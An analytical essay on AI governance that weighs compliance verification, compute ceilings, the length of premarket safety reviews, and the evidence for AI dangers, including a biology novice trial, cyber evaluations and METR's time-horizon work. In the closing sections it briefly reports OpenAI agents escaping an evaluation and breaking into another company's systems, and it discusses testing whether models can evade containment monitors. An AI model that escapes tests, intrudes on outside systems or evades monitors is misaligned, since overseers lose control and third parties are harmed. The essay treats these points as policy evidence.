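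*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways of checking compliance. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure properties such as power use. The other three are whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. The technical methods still need much research before governments could rely on them against a determined cheat. Whistleblower programmes could start soon, but they depend on somebody in a secret project being willing to talk.

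This work could support a requirement for premarket proof of safety as well as a ban. Baker and colleagues want states to be able to verify, among other rules, that companies test powerful models for dangers to international security before deploying them widely. Inspectors could confirm that the model in use was the one the company had tested, but they could not tell from the chips whether the test was adequate.

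Most evasion would involve computing operations too small for inspectors to detect. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that a government could split one large training run among several small data centres or disguise it as ordinary use of a finished model. Research is even harder to detect. Scher's *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) cites a finding that about half of the new methods behind two leading open models needed fewer than eight H100 chips to develop. He considers clusters that small effectively undetectable. Testing whether an idea works at full scale takes far more chips, so it is easier to detect. Scher also thinks that only thousands or tens of thousands of people can advance the frontier, so inspectors could interview many of them. Interviews will help less as AI systems take over the research.

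A limit on training compute can also fail to restrict capable models even if everyone obeys it. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) proposes limits built into chips, with 10²⁵ operations as an example of an initial ceiling. By Epoch AI's estimates, that ceiling would have prohibited GPT-5 but allowed the almost equally capable Kimi K2.5. Al Ramiah and colleagues expect this problem and propose that experts revise the ceiling regularly, though the experts would have to act within months.

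### Koonin's credit card

Koonin thinks there is almost nothing for inspectors to find. He writes that a determined actor doesn't need a secret industrial complex, because "a credit card and a cloud account will suffice". How true this is depends on what the actor wants to do.

Running an existing model is inexpensive. A trillion parameters compressed to half a byte each take up 500 gigabytes, which fits in the memory of one server with eight H100s. At $2 per chip per hour, renting that server costs $16 an hour. Adapting a model is also fairly inexpensive, given the House committee's figure of a few thousand dollars for removing safeguards.

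Koonin's own example is a model with 70 billion parameters, which he says someone could train on rented chips without an observer being able to tell the work from weather forecasting. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token. With 15 trillion tokens, a realistic amount, the total is

6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion ≈ 6 × 10²⁴ operations.

An H100 can perform perhaps 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, so the job would take about 4.4 million chip-hours. Running it on 2,000 chips would take three months and cost roughly $9 million, which many companies could afford but few individuals could. The chips would draw about 2 MW, well below what satellites reliably detect, so Koonin is right that an outside observer would probably miss them. But the cloud company would know that somebody had rented 2,000 chips for three months, and a law could require it to check who the customer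 is and report the job.

The claim does not hold for frontier models. Epoch AI roughly estimates that training Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025, took 5 × 10²⁶ operations. By the same arithmetic, that would occupy 100,000 H100s for almost five months and cost about $700 million, excluding failed experiments and salaries. The site would draw 100 MW, ten times the level at which the satellite study found every data centre. Koonin adds that the methods are in the open literature, but knowledge of how to build a bomb also spread early, and inspectors could still monitor nuclear facilities.

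Frontier training runs are visible, but smaller facilities can soon match the models they produce. Kimi K2.5 took about 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations to train, which 2,000 H100s could perform in three months. Inspectors might watch a company train a record-breaking model in a building the size of a shopping centre, and within a year miss another company training an equally capable model in a small warehouse.

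### Whom each policy can reach

A national law requiring premarket proof of safety binds companies with offices, bank accounts or customers in the country. It could also bind those customers. According to *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (Smalley, 2026), the House committees want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to create a list of the AI components in a product. Congress could go further and forbid American businesses to use any model that had not passed a review, and companies such as Airbnb and DoorDash would presumably comply.

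Criminals would still use AI models that had not been approved. The House committee describes attacks on several large South Korean banks in the autumn of 2026. According to public reports, the attacker used a freely available Chinese hacking tool that ran on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. A South Korean approval law would have kept that model out of respectable products, but the attacker could still have used it.

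Published models also weaken nonproliferation. Denying China chips may slow its companies at the frontier, but anyone, including terrorists, can still download the models those companies have already published. In the 1960s, the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to limit the number of nuclear-armed countries and tacitly cooperated to do so. Similar cooperation on AI would require the Chinese government to restrain its own developers. That may not be hopeless, since the House committee says Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models.

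A government that took over its leading AI laboratories would have a shorter monopoly than the four-year nuclear monopoly the United States had after 1945. If others keep catching up as quickly as they have recently, it would be the only one with a given capability for perhaps three to seven months. It could still control whichever systems were strongest at the time, which is what Ben Thompson and Noah Smith mainly want, but it could not stop the public from getting last year's capabilities from abroad.

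### A three-month review and a two-year review

Suppose an American company finishes a model in January, and a foreign rival will publish the weights of an equally capable one in July. Suppose also that misuse does one unit of harm per month when anyone can download such a model, a tenth of a unit when people can use it only through a service with safeguards, and none when the public has no access. Assume for now that the American model does no extra harm once the rival's is available. The table shows the total harm over two years, depending on how the American company wants to release its model.

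| Length of review | Company offers a guarded service | Company publishes the weights |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.6 | 24 |
| Three months | 18.3 | 21 |
| Two years | 18 | 18 |

The two-year review prevents no more harm than a six-month review would, because the rival's model is available for the last 18 months of the review. During that time, the American company's customers go without its product or switch to the rival's. If the rival keeps publishing at the same pace, by the end of the review the free models will match those that American companies finished 18 months after the one under review. A review much longer than the rival's lag therefore makes little sense without an agreement that also binds the rival.

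A three-month review saves 0.3 units if the company plans a guarded service and 3 units if it plans to publish the weights. If the reviewers find the model dangerous and block publication, the review saves 6 units. This is a reason to review open-weight releases more strictly than services that a company can switch off.

Supporters of review can reply that the table leaves out what defenders do with the time a review gives them. Repairing flaws like those that Anthropic's partners found with Mythos Preview also protects people against the rival's model. If three months of repairs prevented 15% of the harm after July, that would be 2.7 units, nine times what the same review of a guarded service prevents by itself. The benefit would be smaller for biological weapons, because three months is too short to develop and distribute a vaccine.

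The July date may also depend on the review. If the rival learns mainly by imitating the American model's answers, its six months begin when the model goes on sale, not when the company finishes it. A three-month review would then delay the rival's model until October, and a two-year review would delay it beyond the period in the table. The review would probably delay the rival somewhat, but by less than its full length, since the rival can do its own research and imitate other companies' models during the review. Evidence about how much rivals rely on imitation would therefore help a regulator decide how long the review should last.

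Finally, the rival may never publish, either because it decides to charge for its model or because its government forbids the release. Suppose the chance of this is one half. The expected harm over two years is then 9 units if the American company withholds its weights, compared with 24 if it publishes them in January. Withholding them avoids 15 units of harm, rather than the 6 it would avoid if the rival were certain to publish in July. The American company can reconsider if the rival does publish, and will have lost six months. But it cannot withdraw its weights once it has published them, even if the rival never publishes.

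## How the size of the danger is known

To judge whether a model's danger outweighs its benefits, a regulator needs to know how bad the worst outcome would be, how likely it is, and whether this model could cause it. Good evidence on one of these questions can leave the others unanswered. Virologists are confident that a new pandemic virus could kill millions of people, but a regulator cannot infer from this whether a certain chatbot would help anyone make one.

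Public warnings about AI often concern only the worst outcome. In May 2023, hundreds of leading AI researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement did not give a probability or name a specific AI system.

### From a calculation to Hiroshima

Physicists had a fair idea of what a nuclear bomb would do five years before anyone built one. Frisch and Peierls (1940), two refugee physicists at the University of Birmingham, wrote a secret memorandum for the British government, *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940*. They predicted that a uranium bomb would release as much energy as 1,000 tons of dynamite and probably destroy the centre of a big city. They also described a critical size, below which a piece of uranium-235 would be "absolutely safe" and above which it would explode.

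Frisch and Peierls put the critical mass of uranium-235 at about 600 grams. *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum* (Reed, 2025) gives the modern figure as about 46 kilograms, nearly 80 times as much. *Comments on the Frisch-Peierls Estimate of the Critical Mass* (Pearson, 2024) traces the mistake to a guess about how readily fast neutrons split uranium-235. The guess was much too high, so they underestimated how far a neutron travels before splitting a nucleus. The critical radius depends on that distance, and mass grows with the cube of the radius, so a roughly fourfold error in the radius produced the error in the mass.

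The physicist Cameron Reed nevertheless calls their analysis "fundamentally sound" in *Revisiting the Frisch–Peierls Memorandum* (2024). The mistake made the bomb look much easier to build than it was but did not affect the conclusion that such a bomb could wreck a city. They underestimated its power, since the Hiroshima bomb released about 15 times the energy they predicted.

Frisch and Peierls also wrote that their conclusions did not rest on direct experiments, that the only uncertainty was the critical size, and that separating a small amount of uranium could settle it. Over the next five years, physicists in Britain and the United States made the measurements. The Trinity test in July 1945 then showed that a plutonium bomb worked. Los Alamos never tested the complete uranium bomb before its use on Hiroshima, because the design was simple and the physicists trusted their measurements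 of its parts. Estimates of the deaths at Hiroshima and Nagasaki by the end of 1945 range from about 110,000 to 210,000.

Physicists had strong evidence about the bomb before any disaster, because they knew which quantities an explosion depended on and could measure them without destroying a city.

### What nobody has verified about nuclear war

Hiroshima and Nagasaki showed what one bomb does to a city, but not what thousands would do to the world. The theory of nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities blocks sunlight and ruins harvests, relies on climate models, and scientists still disagree about how severe the effect would be. *Today's AI Threat*, an essay in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, argues that AI resembles nuclear winter more than nuclear attack because it disrupts global systems in uncertain and complex ways. If that is right, the nuclear comparison lends less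 support to claims about AI's worst outcome than it seems to, because the closest nuclear counterpart is itself a prediction.

No one knows how likely nuclear war is, either. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war for 81 years. If the annual chance has been constant, this record is consistent, at 95% confidence, with any value up to about 3.6%. A nuclear attack within a century would be almost certain at 3.6% a year, but would have about a 1% chance at 0.01% a year. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median nuclear specialist gave an 8% chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100. The median superforecaster (a person with an excellent forecasting record) gave a 4% chance.

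Governments restricted nuclear weapons without waiting for agreement on this number. It was enough to know that any working bomb could destroy a city. For AI, the equivalent would be good evidence that a particular model can cause terrible harm, even if nobody can say how often people would use it that way.

### A trial with 153 novices

The most direct evidence on whether AI helps amateurs make viruses comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). In the summer of 2025, the researchers had 153 people with little laboratory experience work alone on tasks modelled on building a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was a kind that doctors use in gene therapy. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the safety classifiers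 switched off. The other 76 had only the internet. Everyone had up to 39 four-hour sessions.

The main measure was whether a participant could grow cells, assemble the right DNA and produce the virus. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five people without it (6.6%) did all three. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any AI model.

AI may still have made a difference despite these results. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but so few people succeeded that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks and usually got further through each one. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62.

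The participants also had an easier task than a terrorist would, because they worked in a fully equipped laboratory, did not have to obtain the materials, and did the steps as separate exercises. But a terrorist might have more training or spend longer learning to use the models, and the models have improved since the study. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

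Even a precise ratio between success rates with and without AI would not be enough for a regulator to calculate the chance of a catastrophe. If one attempt in a million would succeed without AI, a 1.4-fold increase adds 0.4 successes per million attempts. If one in 100 would succeed, the same increase adds 4,000 per million. Nobody knows which starting rate is closer to the truth, or how many people would try.

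The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is unclear, as it is here. If a government had to show that these models were dangerous, this trial would not have been enough. A developer that had to show that the models raised an amateur's chances by no more than half would also have failed, because the range extends well above 1.5.

### Hacking in tests and in the field

Testers can study hacking more directly, because they can build a simulated network and watch a model attack it. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen tests, most of which measure the ability to exploit a known software flaw. It put Claude Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% range from 3 to 13 months. Mythos Preview also completed one simulated attack from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) in three of ten attempts, which no other model had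 completed.

Epoch AI was less sure that Mythos was much better at finding flaws. In May 2026, the number of serious flaws recorded at 21 organisations was 262% above its 2025 level. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of its models, so part of the rise may have come from people searching harder. Mythos found one minor flaw in curl, a widely used and heavily checked program, and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos found more than earlier tools had.

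People who followed the evidence closely drew different conclusions. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* calls for urgent action on national security grounds. Wiblin's *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?* puts the chance of overstatement at 50/50. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* calls the model a step up, but AISI could not tell whether it could attack well-defended systems, as the journalist Tom Quinn reported. This uncertainty matters a good deal because an attack on a power grid or a bank would have to get past people trying to stop it.

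Reports of real attacks provide some of the missing evidence. On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). Attackers were combining hacking tools with cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models. The NCSC added that the weaknesses they exploited were not new, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen.

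The NCSC's findings concern how often a moderate kind of harm occurs. They do not show how bad an attack with the strongest models could be, because Anthropic had restricted those models or put safeguards around them. They also show how late such evidence arrives. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that on 3 November officials had not yet seen exploitation rise in step with the surge in newly discovered flaws. But according to the agency's December publication, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), AI-assisted attacks had been increasing for about two months by 3 November. A regulator who relied on incident reports would usually learn about a dangerous ability only after attackers had begun to use it.

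### Long tasks and automated research

Loss of control is harder to test than hacking, so researchers measure abilities that might lead to it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. METR's original results showed it doubling every four months, a rate that would increase it eightfold in a year, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues added much longer tasks and found that abilities useful for AI research are still improving rapidly but becoming harder to measure.

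The individual figures are rough. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, March 2026) noted that the estimated time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, but the 95% range ran from 5.3 to 66 because the model had nearly exhausted the tests then in use. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) makes the more basic objection that no measure of AI has units like the degree Celsius, which is the same amount of heating anywhere on the scale. A model with twice the time horizon of another is therefore not necessarily twice as capable, let alone twice as dangerous.

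Most of METR's tasks have answers that a computer can check. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful, Newsroom America reported. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A system that lacks judgement might be less able to take power from humans, though it could still do great damage by carrying out a bad plan efficiently.

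METR came closer to measuring the danger when it studied whether AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. According to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR mainly found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (range 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI probably caused most of the acceleration. He infers that AI could be less than a year from fully improving itself, which he expects would probably kill everyone. METR measured only the acceleration. To predict extinction from that, one must also assume that the acceleration continues, that the resulting systems have harmful aims and that nobody can stop them.

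Outsiders cannot check even the acceleration well. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of that evidence could plausibly be read in several ways. Anthropic said it made the redactions to avoid helping other developers move faster. That is a sensible reason, but the public still has to trust a summary.

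### Forecasts of extinction and Khlaaf's objection

Estimates of the chance of extinction come mostly from asking people. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, the median answer was a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control over the future. In the 2022 tournament, the median AI specialist put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Although the two groups had months to debate, their median estimates still differed by a factor of about eight.

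These figures show what informed people believe, but nobody can check them against results. Forecasts that people can check have been wrong in both directions. Before the biology trial, a panel of experts and superforecasters predicted that 27% of the novices with AI would complete the core tasks, five times the actual rate. In January 2026, Cotra predicted a time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, but within weeks she thought this was much too low.

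Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer at the AI Now Institute who has worked on nuclear plants, objects to the nuclear comparison because nuclear risk rests on mechanisms that scientists have studied. They can explain how a chain reaction starts, how a reactor core melts and what radiation does to the body. Extinction from AI is hypothetical, and nobody has traced it through a comparable series of tested steps. Stating the AI risk as a number like 5% can make it look like nuclear risk, even though the number comes from a survey rather than from known physics.

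Her objection is strong against claims about extinction. Frisch and Peierls also described something that did not exist, but they worked from measured facts about fission and named the experiment that would settle the main uncertainty. People who expect AI to cause extinction disagree about how it would happen and rarely name a measurement that would change their minds.

It is weaker for the dangers that would usually concern a regulator. Scientists understand how a virus spreads and kills, and engineers understand how an attacker can shut down a hospital's computers. They do not know how much a given model adds to the danger, but they can test that. A hypothetical danger can also quickly become a documented one. As Philip Fox notes in *5 Takes on Mythos*, the International AI Safety Report discussed AI-assisted cyberattacks largely as hypothetical in 2025 and described real ones in 2026.

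In *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, Makrehchi (2025) makes a more modest comparison. He thinks AI resembles nuclear technology in its consequences, not its physics, because both can cause irreversible harm on a global scale. Khlaaf could reply that we know the consequences of nuclear weapons from their physics. Without a similar basis for knowing the consequences of AI, the resemblance is an assumption.

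### Waiting for a demonstration

The usual answer to Khlaaf is that a demonstration of extinction would come too late. Frisch and Peierls reasoned similarly that, because separating enough uranium would take months at best, it would "obviously be too late" for Britain to start making a bomb once it knew that Germany had one.

Their argument was reasonable, but it led Britain to start work on a bomb. The Allies learned only late in the war that Germany had made little progress towards a weapon. By then, fear of a German bomb, which nobody could verify, had helped start the programme that produced actual nuclear weapons. An AI company that fears a rival's superintelligence can use the same reasoning to justify moving faster. The argument against waiting therefore supports premarket proof only if something also restrains the rivals.

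It also leaves out measurements that can test a theory before a disaster occurs. Los Alamos learned this way that its uranium bomb would work before the bomb was used on a city. An AI developer can likewise test a model's hacking ability on a simulated network, or an amateur's laboratory skills on a harmless virus. Loss of control is harder to test safely, because a system capable of escaping might escape from the test. OpenAI's agents were not superintelligent, but they escaped during an evaluation and broke into another company's systems.

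In an analysis for the Modern War Institute at West Point, the defence analyst Iskander Rehman calls another difficulty threshold observability. When the Soviet Union secretly tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, American and British weather aircraft collected radioactive particles on paper filters. Some senior officials in Washington still refused to believe it until they saw more evidence. Governments have since built a network of 300 stations to detect nuclear tests, according to Baker. Rehman thinks nothing like the filters will exist for superintelligence. Rival governments probably will not know when one of them has crossed the threshold, and people may accept it only gradually.

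A critical mass is a physical boundary, but AI may not have a single threshold to observe. An AI system might gain one dangerous ability this year and another the next, while remaining poor at something else that a takeover would require. If a rule came into force when a company built superintelligence, people would argue about whether it had. Lawmakers would do better to choose abilities that testers can observe, and to set the level that triggers the rule before anyone is sure that level is dangerous.

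### What should trigger a proof requirement

The evidence does not show that releasing an AI model could be as grave as a nuclear mistake. Supporters of premarket proof of safety do not need to claim that it could. The FDA requires trials of a new drug because nobody yet knows how dangerous it is, not because the agency assumes it is deadly.

But a government needs some positive reason to suspect serious harm, not just uncertainty, before it puts the burden of proof on the developer. Nobody has proved that a new video game is harmless, and no regulator asks for proof. The 1938 drug law followed the deaths of more than 100 people from a medicine made with a poisonous solvent, so legislators already knew what an untested drug could do.

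A calculation shows how strong that reason has to be. As in the earlier examples, suppose a catastrophe would mean a loss of 100,000 and a year's delay a loss of 10. Suppose also that a dangerous model has a 1% chance of causing the catastrophe, so releasing it means an expected loss of 1,000. A three-month review means a loss of 2.5 from delay. Assume it catches half of the dangerous models and wrongly holds back one safe model in ten for another year. If no rival releases an equally dangerous model, the review is worthwhile when the chance that the model is dangerous is above about 1 in 140.

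If the catastrophe would mean a loss of only 1,000, the model would have to be at least 58% likely to be dangerous to justify testing. Doubt about the size of the loss therefore greatly changes how much suspicion a regulator needs before requiring testing, but it does not remove the case for it. Someone who doubts that AI could do as much harm as a nuclear bomb can still support requiring premarket proof of safety for models that give specific cause for concern.

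A reasonable minimum would be that experts understand how the harm could happen on a large scale, and that the model has performed a difficult step towards it in a realistic test, better than people could with existing tools. Mythos Preview would have met this standard for hacking when it completed a simulated attack that no earlier model had completed. That result and Epoch AI's review give a regulator enough reason to ask the developer for evidence that the model would not cause a catastrophe, though neither proves that it could.

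The models in the biology trial would probably not have met that trigger, judging by the trial's results. Anthropic used a stricter one in May 2025, when it gave Claude Opus 4 stronger safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people make biological weapons. The novices in the trial then used Opus 4, among other models, and did not do significantly better on the main measure. The precaution may have been unnecessary for amateurs like these, or the trial may have been too small to show why it was needed. A trigger based on what a developer cannot rule out will catch more of the dangerous models but also more of the safe ones, especially where the tests are poor.

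One compromise is to require a better test when a model scores high on a cheap one. When a model scores near the maximum on a written virology test, that test can no longer show that the model is safe, so the developer would have to run a laboratory trial or provide other evidence. This would also address the problem Cotra describes, in which models become too capable for the tests to measure. Baker gives the example of a rule that would stop a training run once a model reached a set level of hacking ability on an objective benchmark. Legislators would have to let experts replace the benchmark often, and it would be better to define the level by a task, such as taking over a simulated hospital network, than by a score.

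Experts disagree on how loss of control would cause harm, so the first part of the standard is hard to meet. Makrehchi suggests watching for systems that materially improve their own training without human oversight. A government could use this as a trigger, along with tests of whether a model can evade the monitors meant to contain it. METR's study suggests that AI research is moving toward such systems, but a regulator could not apply the trigger from a redacted report. It would first need a law that gave it the evidence Anthropic withheld from the public.

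Once a trigger applied, the developer would have to prove its model safe only from the danger that set off the trigger, not from every way AI might end the world. If a model could take over the simulated hospital network, for example, its developer would have to show that its safeguards stopped customers from attacking a real one.
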